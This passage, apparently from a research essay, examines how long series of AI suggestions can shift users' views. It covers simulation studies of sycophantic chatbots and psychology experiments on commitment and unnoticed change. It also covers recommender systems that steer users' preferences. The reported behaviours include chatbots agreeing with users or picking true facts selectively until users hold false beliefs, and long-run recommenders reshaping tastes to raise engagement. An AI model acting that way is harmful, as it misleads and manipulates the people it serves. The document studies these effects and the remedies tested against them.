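| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 99% |

For the first few edits, chance matters much more than bias. Their effects are equal at 16 edits, and by 100 the effect of bias is two and a half times as large. In general, the effects are equal when the number of edits is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean shift. Halving the bias therefore only delays this point from 16 edits to 64.

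The writer would find this bias very hard to spot. Even if she measured every edit exactly, she would need about 64 of them before the average shift was two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for calling an effect real. She could also easily see a bias that wasn't there, because 100 unbiased edits would still typically move her text about two points in one direction or the other. To distinguish bias from chance, a researcher would have to follow many writers. If 100 writers each accepted 100 edits with this bias, the random variation would nearly cancel out, and the average shift would be 5 points, give or take 0.2.

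All this assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that the random part of one edit does not affect the next. In a real conversation, one accepted formal paragraph may well lead to another. If, on average, half of each random deviation carried over to the next edit, and the variation per edit stayed the same, the spread among writers after 100 edits would be about 3.4 points instead of 2, while the expected shift would still be 5.

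### What correction changes

The arithmetic also assumes that the writer never corrects the drift. Suppose that at each step she notices how far the text has moved from her original style and undoes a tenth of the distance:

next position = current position + 0.05 − 0.1 × current position + random variation

The text then stops drifting 0.5 points from the start, because at that distance her correction removes the 0.05 that each edit adds. The random spread also stops growing, at about 0.46. After 100 edits the text is about half a point from the start, compared with five points if she never corrects it.

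Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found a pattern like this in language models that played the part of users with a goal. They measured how far each model's predicted words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which kept the original goal in view, and fitted the equation

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence settles at −a/b, which for the writer is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. In the paper's tests, the divergence levelled off. For one small model, reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated level at which it settles from 20.4 to 17.6.

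Those conversations lasted only about ten turns, and at ten edits the writer's bias would still be smaller than the random spread. A negative b can also come from noisy measurement, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people correct their own drift this way.

Correction also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose the writer judges each edit against her current sense of her own style, and that sense moves a tenth of the way towards the current text each time. The text then stays about a quarter of a point from her sense of her style. She keeps making corrections and they seem to work, but after 100 edits her prose has still moved about 2.6 points. If her sense of her style kept up with the text completely, she would correct nothing, like the self-torturer, and her prose would move the full five points.

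### Conversation with an agreeable chatbot

A sycophantic chatbot's bias depends on what the user has just said, whereas the bias in the thesis writer's case is the same whatever she thinks. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled the sycophantic case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, after reports of people who became certain of outlandish ideas during long chats. In one illustration, a woman wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out undecided. She is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, meaning she changes her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about the chatbot.

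Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says that they are dangerous 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot decides what to tell her. With probability π, it gives whatever reply best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
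4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot picked a true fact at random.

The parameter π sets how sycophantic the chatbot is, from 0, where it is impartial, to 1, where it always tells the user what she wants to hear. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models. The chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular, so if she becomes certain of a falsehood, the exchange itself is the cause.

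A fact that suggests danger is 3/5 likely if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 likely if they are safe, so each message reporting such a fact multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs only twelve of these messages to pass 99% certainty. Eleven bring the odds to about 86 to 1, just under 99%, and the twelfth brings them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Messages pointing the other way cancel these out one for one, so she passes 99% when the messages suggesting danger outnumber the others by twelve.

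With an impartial chatbot this hardly ever happens. Only 40% of its messages suggest danger, and the chance that these ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A sycophantic chatbot becomes more likely to send another such message as she grows surer that vaccines are dangerous. When these messages outnumber the others by five, she is 88% sure and says so 88% of the time, and a chatbot with π = 1 agrees every time.

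Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point. The rate was very low for the impartial chatbot (π = 0), significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and about one half at π = 1. At π = 1, the replies carry no information about vaccines, and what the user comes to believe depends largely on which opinion she happens to voice first. They also tested a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what she had said. It misled her less often than the agreeing chatbot at every π above 0, so agreement did more harm than false claims alone.

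### Two remedies tested in the model

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot misled the user less often when it could report only true facts. But it could still choose which facts to report, and the rate at which it misled the user still rose with π. The increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

Their settings show how true facts can mislead her. At least one of the chatbot's two facts suggests danger 64% of the time, so a chatbot with π = 1 can usually find a true fact to support her when she says that vaccines are dangerous. While she is undecided, 40% of its messages suggest danger, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Once she has received three more messages suggesting danger than safety, she is 77% sure that vaccines are dangerous and says so more often. The share of messages suggesting danger then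 rises to 53%, so the true facts she receives tend to strengthen her false belief.

The other remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who fully understands how the chatbot chooses its replies but has to estimate its level of sycophancy, π, from the conversation. The warning lowered the rate of false certainty at every level of sycophancy. The rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell from 0.6 upwards, because the user quickly notices when a chatbot agrees with nearly everything. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to discount because many of its replies are informative.

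When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, false certainty was again less common than for users without a warning, but it was significantly above the impartial level from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the one that made things up, probably because selective facts are harder to recognise as sycophancy than invented ones. The researchers compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can increase convictions by choosing which evidence to seek, even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

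### What the simulated rates mean

Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers by hand to be plausible, so these rates are not forecasts. They note that a user who starts out more confident of the truth is misled less often. The rates also depend heavily on the strength of each message. If a message multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 1.5, the user would need to hear 49 more messages for danger than against it to pass 99%, and far fewer conversations would reach that level in 100 rounds.

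The simulations show how a user can become certain of something false without being stupid or thinking wishfully. They also show that a chatbot can cause this without saying anything false. Researchers need records of real conversations to find out how many people this happens to.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) treats the drift in this model as a theoretical minimum because real users also bring emotions, unclear goals and social needs to a conversation. But real people also have protections that the woman in the model lacks. She has no doctor, no newspaper and no friend who thinks she is wrong, and she never closes the chat before round 100. Her drift is therefore not a minimum for real users in general, though it may be for someone who relies on the chatbot alone.

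Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, added one of these protections, a tendency to return to one's earlier view. They measure belief by H, the logarithm of the odds of the false view, so that H = 0 means undecided. If the person has no initial leaning either way, H changes at the rate

aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the pull of the conversation. Its strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term is the pull back towards indecision, where r measures how readily the person changes their mind. Sinh H is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when H is large. Any leaning fades away if a is less than 2r, but if a is greater than 2r, even a slight leaning grows until the person settles on one side.

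In this model, a moderate amount of sycophancy may have no lasting effect, while slightly more tips the person into a stable false belief. The thesis writer's steady bias, by contrast, produced some drift however often she corrected it. The false belief need not be extreme. With r = 0.5, the tipping point is a = 1, and even at a = 2 the person settles at about 90% confidence, well below the 99% threshold that Chandra and colleagues used. Strong enough outside evidence can also undo the false belief in the model. But nobody has measured a or r in real users, so we can't say which side of the tipping point most of them are on.

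### A test with people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, built a related model and tested it on people. In their model, a person tells a chatbot their guess about a pattern, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit the guess. The person takes these for a fair sample and becomes more confident. Across many people, the average belief doesn't move towards the truth, because each chatbot only gives examples that fit what its user already suspected.

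In the test, 557 people tried to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guessed "each number goes up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel confirmed without getting any closer to the real rule. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence and received a new sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

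When the chatbot gave random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did, which was no better than the 8.4% among participants whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The default chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as the confirming one. So the mechanism in the model can operate in real people, even when nobody has told the chatbot to be agreeable.

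One result fits less well. Chatbots told to contradict people's guesses should have helped much more than those that confirmed them, but 14.1% of participants found the rule with the contradicting chatbots and 8.4% with the confirming ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The typical session also took about five minutes and concerned a rule participants had no reason to care about, so the experiment shows little about beliefs people hold for months.

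## Experiments on small commitments and unnoticed change

A formal model has to assume something about how accepting one suggestion affects the next decision. Psychologists have tested this effect since the 1960s, mostly by getting people to agree to something small and then asking for something large. Others have tested whether people notice when their choices or opinions have changed. Both questions matter in the bakery owner's case. If joining the delivery service made her readier to clear out the tables, the series itself was influencing her choices. And if she no longer remembered what she had wanted from the shop, she wouldn't have learned much by thinking it over in the ninth month.

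### Asking for something small first

In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let five or six men into her home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list every household product she owned. Some of the women had taken a call about a short survey on soap three days before. Each group had 36 women.

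| What happened in the earlier call | Agreed to the household search |
|---|---|
| There was no earlier call | 22.2% |
| The caller only introduced himself and his organisation | 27.8% |
| The woman agreed to answer questions, but the caller didn't ask them | 33.3% |
| The woman answered eight questions about soap | 52.8% |

This is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one. Answering the questions seems to have mattered more than agreeing to answer them, but the difference between those two groups was only seven women and could be due to chance.

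Freedman and Fraser then went from door to door asking people to put a large, badly lettered road-safety sign in their front yard. Only 16.7% of people who had not been visited before agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different visitor had asked four other groups either to put up a three-inch-square sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Of those asked to put up the small driving sign, 76% agreed to the large one, compared with 47% to 48% of each of the other three groups. Even a request to sign a petition about California's beauty apparently made people more willing to put up the large sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a favour come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

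Later researchers found much smaller effects. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled the studies and found that nearly half showed no effect or the opposite effect. A year later, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon estimated a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, compared with about 0.32 for the household study's main comparison and about 0.59 for the largest difference in the sign study.

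With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 could mean that agreement rises from 41.5% to 58.5%. That increase would be useful to a charity knocking on a thousand doors, but on the simplest reading, about five in six people would have given the same answer in either group.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, note that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. They repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. The effect appeared in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and it was insignificant in both countries in 2013.

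Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only with a prosocial topic, such as road safety or a charity. The delay between the two requests made no difference, but whether the first one came with an incentive did. The bakery owner put her menu online because she expected to benefit from it, not to help others, so the best-supported form of the effect hardly applies to her.

### Why one yes might lead to another

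*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that a small request can set off. One is self-perception. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do, so an owner who has signed up with a delivery service may conclude that she is the sort of businesswoman who favours deliveries. People also like to be consistent and to honour commitments. But a person who has just done one favour may well feel reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom, when a second request arrives.

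These processes can have opposite effects, so the same procedure may make people more likely to agree in one setting and less likely in another. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999), Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger found that people were less likely to agree to a large request when the same person had made a small one immediately before it than when they heard only the large request. With an AI assistant, the requester is also the same each time, and the next suggestion may come seconds after the last.

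Cognitive dissonance is another possible explanation. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to relieve the discomfort, often by changing one of the thoughts. Someone who has replaced her tables with a packing bench but believes a bakery should be a place to sit can ease the conflict by caring less about whether customers can sit.

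Psychologists have usually tested this by getting people to argue against their own views. In a study by Croyle and Cooper (1983), students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus wrote arguments for it. The experimenters reminded some students that they were free to refuse and simply told others to write. According to the theory, students who were told to write have an excuse for writing something they don't believe, while those who chose to write have to resolve the conflict another way, such as by becoming more favorable to the ban. The students who had a choice changed their attitudes more. But the experiment had only ten people in each group, and the reported effect, 2.4 standard deviations, was implausibly large for social psychology.

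Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the study with several improvements, recruiting 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. About three quarters of them spent up to five minutes writing in favour of an unpopular university policy, which in nearly every laboratory was a rise in their own tuition fees. The rest proposed other topics for the university to look into. Most students had rated the policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) at least a week earlier, and they rated it again straight after writing.

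| Task | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| Arguing for it, after a reminder that they could refuse | 1.00 |
| Arguing for it, on instruction | 0.97 |
| Writing about other topics, after a reminder that they could refuse | 0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale) but did not affect their attitudes. Writing the arguments changed their attitudes by about half a point. The writers were still firmly against higher fees afterwards, with an average rating of about 2.6.

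It's unclear whether dissonance caused the half-point difference. Students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about other topics, as the theory predicts. But among the free writers, those who felt worst ended up least favourable to the policy. This counts against the idea that discomfort changes people's minds, although the most committed opponents may have felt the worst and moved the least. Vaidis and colleagues consider it plausible that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up good reasons, which wouldn't require any discomfort.

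### The argument over the failed replication

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones criticised the replication because students who wrote under instruction rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Pauer and colleagues, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, instead of by what the experimenter had said. Students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the replication report mentions no pilot test. The team tried out fifteen possible essay topics beforehand, but that isn't the same as a trial run of the whole procedure.

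In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied on behalf of the replication team. They found nine earlier studies whose low-choice participants had felt even freer, and whose authors still read the results as support for the theory. They also noted that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. A student with strong views about tuition fees may both feel less free when writing against those views and be less likely to change their mind, in which case the feeling of freedom doesn't cause the change.

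The review by Sleegers and colleagues makes the older evidence look weak. It lists about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind. Only one had more than 55 people per condition, and many had about ten. None was preregistered, meaning that the researchers hadn't publicly committed to a plan before collecting the data. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance.

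The disputed comparison matters less for people who use AI assistants, because they nearly always know that they can say no. Their situation is closest to that of the two groups of students who were reminded that they could refuse, and those groups differed by about half a point. But the students produced the arguments themselves. An owner who only reads an assistant's three reasons to close the counter on weekdays may persuade herself less than if she had thought of them. On the other hand, the students spent only five minutes writing, which is very little compared with nine months of planning.

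### Staying with a failing plan

People may also stick to a course because they have already put money or effort into it. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive allocating research money between a company's divisions. Some chose a division to fund, learned how it had performed, and then divided a further $20 million. Others made only the later decision, after another executive had supposedly made the earlier one. The division's results were either good or bad. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then received bad news gave it the most, about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave less than $10 million. Staw proposed that people who feel responsible for a poor decision invest more to justify it, a pattern he called escalation of commitment.

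Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that failed replication and one mixed result. A preregistered attempt in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

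Most of this research also uses imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested the role of personal responsibility with real consequences. A person may also be right to keep paying for a failing project. Past losses don't matter in themselves, and another $10 million may well be worth spending if it's likely to bring back $12 million.

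Even if the effect is reliable, it explains only some long series of suggestions. The owner's deliveries were making money, so she had no failure to justify. A novelist who has accepted forty plot changes from an assistant, and now suspects the book has become worse, is more like Staw's students. If escalation comes from a need to defend one's own decision, the novelist might find it easier to give up changes she can blame on the assistant.

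Three of these lines of research give some reason to think that accepting one suggestion encourages accepting another, but none shows a large and dependable effect. Even without such an effect, people might end up far from their aims if the suggestions all lean the same way, especially if they don't notice.

### Defending choices they never made

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the other photograph instead. People detected at most 26% of the swaps. In the remaining cases,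 they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only that face had.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. A passing preference between two strangers' faces matters little, so the team went on to test opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey about moral principles or current moral issues. A slip of paper hidden in the form then reversed the wording of two statements they had answered. When participants read their answers back and explained them, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Many argued at length for the opposite of what they had marked.

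In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues used the method during a Swedish election campaign. They altered the answers of 162 voters on issues that divided the left from the right. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted an overall score that put them in the wrong political camp.

The false answers can also affect later opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found that people who accepted an altered answer shifted their opinions towards it and still leaned that way a week later. The shift was larger among those who had explained the answer. This fits what Vaidis and colleagues found, that people move towards a position after producing arguments for it.

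The original team ran most of these studies, although other laboratories have also obtained the basic effect. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the person recall in detail how they had made the decision. People detected 80% of the swaps with this help and missed most of them without it. Recalling a decision in detail can therefore help people notice a change, but asking them why they chose something may only prompt them to make up a reason.

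Choice blindness suggests that people may miss errors when they review a summary of their past decisions, which is a common check. Suppose an assistant keeps notes between sessions and wrongly records that the bakery owner wanted to cut the counter's hours. When she reads the summary a month later, she might miss the error and even give good reasons for the cut. Choice blindness doesn't explain how she got from tables to packing benches, though, because nobody secretly swapped her decisions.

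### Misremembering earlier opinions

A person needs to know where she started to see that she has drifted. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested how well people remember their earlier views. They asked American high-school students for their opinions on several issues, including busing pupils to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups. In each group, someone working for the researchers argued persuasively against the students' position, and the students' views shifted substantially. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers as exactly as they could, and told them that the answers would be checked.

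Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered their earlier answers well. Those who had changed their minds remembered their old view as close to their new one. The students who began in favour of busing recalled, on average, that they had been against it.

Goethals and Reckman's groups were small, and the persuasion took place in a single session, but studies with other designs have found similar results. Gregory Markus's *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986) used a national panel of American parents and their grown children who had stated their political views in 1973. When they were asked in 1982 what those views had been, their answers were closer to their current opinions than to the ones they had given in 1973. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams had students read a one-sided text about whether smacking children is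 an effective form of discipline. Readers whose beliefs changed tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

This makes it hard to settle the matter by asking the bakery owner. If she says in the ninth month that she always meant to build a delivery business, she may be sincere and still be wrong. So may a user who tells a researcher that an assistant hasn't changed his views. An email the owner sent a friend the week she opened, saying she wanted to know her neighbours, would be better evidence of her first aims than her memory.

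But these memory errors don't show whether the students' opinions changed for the better or for the worse. Someone persuaded by good arguments may also forget ever having disagreed.

### Gradual change and sudden change

The worry about small steps also assumes that people accept gradual changes they would have rejected if the changes had been sudden. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested this in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), which reports four laboratory studies. Participants acted as auditors. In each round, they approved or rejected another person's estimate of how much money was in a jar of coins, and the estimator could earn more from a higher figure. The estimates rose to the same inflated level gradually in one condition and suddenly in another. The auditors approved more of the inflated estimates when the rise was gradual.

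The design resembles a long series of approvals more closely than the two-request experiments do, because each estimate looked reasonable next to the one before. The self-torturer compared settings of his dial in the same way. But the result needs independent confirmation. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four later papers. She denies the misconduct, and the 2009 paper was not one of the four.

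Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the reverse in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. Their participants played a game in which they could bribe an official to gain an unfair advantage. In four experiments, people were more likely to commit serious corruption when the opportunity came at once than when minor acts led up to it. These participants were deciding about their own conduct, whereas Gino and Bazerman's were judging someone else's. A single act may also be easier to excuse than a habit. The experiments don't support a general rule that people accept gradually what they would refuse if it came suddenly.

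A person's standard can change along with what they are judging. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue. Participants said whether each dot was blue. For some of them, the blue dots gradually became rarer, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to stay consistent. In similar experiments, people judged more neutral faces threatening as threatening faces became rarer, and rejected more harmless research proposals as unethical ones became rarer.

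The groups in these experiments were small, often a few dozen people, but each person made hundreds of judgements. The results seem to depend heavily on feedback. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), Lyu and colleagues found that people widened the category when nobody told them whether they were right. When they learned the correct answer after each judgement, they narrowed it and missed more of the rare items. Unlike a judgement about a dot, the question of whether the bakery owner's shop still counts as a neighbourhood bakery has no correct answer that anyone could give her after each decision.

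The effect could keep a long series of suggestions going. After the assistant has helped the owner fix the slow mornings and muddled orders, she may start to see smaller things as problems, such as a customer who takes four minutes to choose a bun. If she asks every week what to improve, she may never run out of answers, even though the shop has fewer faults each time.

Levari and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, making blue dots more common, and people called fewer of the in-between dots blue. If the same holds for decisions about a bakery, a change that takes something away from the counter might stand out in the first month but seem ordinary in the eighth, after a dozen similar ones. This is a guess based on how people judged dots, and it would need its own test.

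### Requesters who want something

Most experiments on commitment have only two steps, so they can't show whether small pushes add up. The thesis writer's prose changed a lot because the same bias shaped a hundred edits. If granting one request makes people slightly more willing to grant the next, the effect might grow with each request, level off after the second, or turn into irritation by the fifth.

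Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) is unusual for its long series of steps. Forty men believed they were giving another volunteer electric shocks, using thirty switches that rose in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. Twenty-six of them continued to 450. The gradual increase may have contributed, since a man who has just given 300 volts has no obvious reason to refuse at 315. But Milgram didn't test a version that started near the top, and an experimenter stood by telling the men to go on, so the study can't separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the orders.

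Freedman and Fraser's callers wanted access to people's cupboards, and Milgram's experimenter wanted the men to continue. The bakery owner's AI assistant had no such goal. The owner chose the project, asked for help with it and used the suggestions for her own ends. She had no stranger to oblige, and agreeing gave her no reason to think of herself as a helpful person, so some of the pressure in the experiments was missing. But she may also have been less wary. A householder who opens the door to someone with a clipboard expects to be asked for something, and few people expect that from advice they have requested.

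At least one experiment has tested the foot-in-the-door effect with a chatbot making the requests. In *AI-Based Chatbots in Customer Service and Their Effects on User Compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021), 153 people used a fictional bank's customer-service chatbot that asked them at the end to fill in a feedback survey. People were more likely to agree if the chatbot had first made a smaller request, and also if it had a more human manner. The effect therefore doesn't require a human requester. But the chatbot was asking for a favour on the bank's behalf, it made only one small request beforehand, and the favour took only a few minutes.

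## What recommender systems show about shifting preferences

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a website shows each user, can make thousands of offers to the same person over several years, far more than the experiments on commitment did. The user accepts some and scrolls past the rest, and the system uses those responses to choose what to offer next. Accepting is voluntary and takes one click. Such a feed is probably the closest thing to the bakery owner's thirty suggestions that researchers have studied on a large scale.

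A recommender system can also create a feedback loop, in which its output changes the user and the user's changed behaviour then shapes its next output. A man who watches a few boxing videos might be shown more of them, come to enjoy boxing, and then watch more because he enjoys it. If that happens, the feed has caused a preference shift, a change in what he wants that comes at least partly from what a system showed him.

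### The incentive to make people easier to satisfy

Suppose this man watches 60% of the videos in a mixed feed but at first only 50% of boxing videos. If the feed offers him nothing but boxing, he acquires the taste, and after 20 offers he watches 80% of the boxing videos. Over the first 20 offers, the mixed feed gets 12 views and the boxing feed gets 10. Both reach 18 views at 30 offers, and by 100 offers the mixed feed has 60 views and the boxing feed has 74.

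A system trained to get the next view would show him the mixed feed, but one trained to get as many views as possible over 100 offers would do better by changing his taste first. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. A taste may be easier to satisfy because more content matches it, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Developers don't have to intend this, because training favours whatever behaviour led to more viewing.

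Developers train some recommenders to maximize more than the next click. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system trained on the total reward from a whole session, with later responses counting for less. The system had a higher estimated long-term value than systems trained on single choices. A session is much shorter than the months over which tastes might change, so this training presumably creates less incentive to change them than training over longer periods would.

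Systems that don't look ahead can shift preferences too. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a recommender that treats people's tastes as fixed while its own recommendations pull those tastes towards whatever it shows. Under certain conditions, it still learns what people like. But if it mostly repeats what has worked and rarely recommends anything else, it can push users' preferences towards opposite extremes.

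### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues proposed that developers estimate such shifts before they release a recommender. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u(t), and the item the user picks as another list, x(t). The item's value to the user is u(t) · x(t), calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so someone with a high number for comedy gets more out of a funny video.

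Nobody can observe u(t) directly, but companies record what they offer people and what people pick. Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually pick the items they value most, and train a neural network to find preferences that would make the recorded choices likely. Because the network does this at every step of the record, it also learns how preferences tend to change after particular offers.

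To estimate where a new recommender would lead people before anyone has used it, researchers can simulate its effect on many users. For each user, they take the user's history, have the recommender make an offer, and use a network to simulate the user's choice. They then add that choice to the history and repeat the process.

Someone still has to decide which shifts are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They name a few that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call "safe shifts", and treat anything far from these as suspect. One safe option is for preferences to stay as they were at the start. Another is for them to move as they would if the feed were random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender. They measure the distance from a safe path as the expected value of

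the sum over all t of [u(t) · x(t) − s(t) · x(t)]

where s(t) is what the user's preferences would have been on the safe path. If the man now gets a lot from boxing videos, but would have got little from them after months of a random feed, the distance is large. To discourage such shifts, they train the recommender to choose items that users would value by their initial preferences and by their random-feed preferences, as well as by their current ones.

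The tests used simulated users because nobody knows a real person's preferences well enough to check the estimates. These users gradually adopted preferences that suited what the feed offered. The table gives the total value of the items they chose, scored in three ways.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
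| Trained on the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on the long run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system without a penalty got the most engagement by steering users into one small region of possible tastes. At every step, these users tended to pick what they liked best at the time, but their picks had no value under the preferences they started with.

The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. It worked nearly as well when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on their learned model of the users instead of on the simulated users. But for the system without a penalty, the learned model overestimated the value of the recommended items by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

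Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-run system would benefit from shifting preferences, and they say not all real settings will be like that. The results therefore show that the method can detect and limit such shifts, but not how common they are. The method is also cautious by design. It would penalise a feed that gave someone a lifelong interest in chess if a random feed would never have done so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead sets a budget for such influence, which limits both the total shift and the size of any single step.

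### What YouTube recommends and what people come to think

The strongest claims about recommenders have been about YouTube. Around 2018, critics argued that its recommendations were leading people step by step from ordinary political videos to extreme ones. Someone who watches extreme videos may have wanted them anyway, so researchers need to know what that person would have watched without the recommendations to test the claim.

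In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied this with automated accounts. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video.

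The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for people who watched mainstream news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The recommendations did not become more extreme as an account followed more of them.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the earlier history was 30 videos long or 120. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90 moderate videos, and the change was slower for accounts with the longer history. So YouTube's recommendations depended on what an account had watched before, but only briefly in the sidebar.

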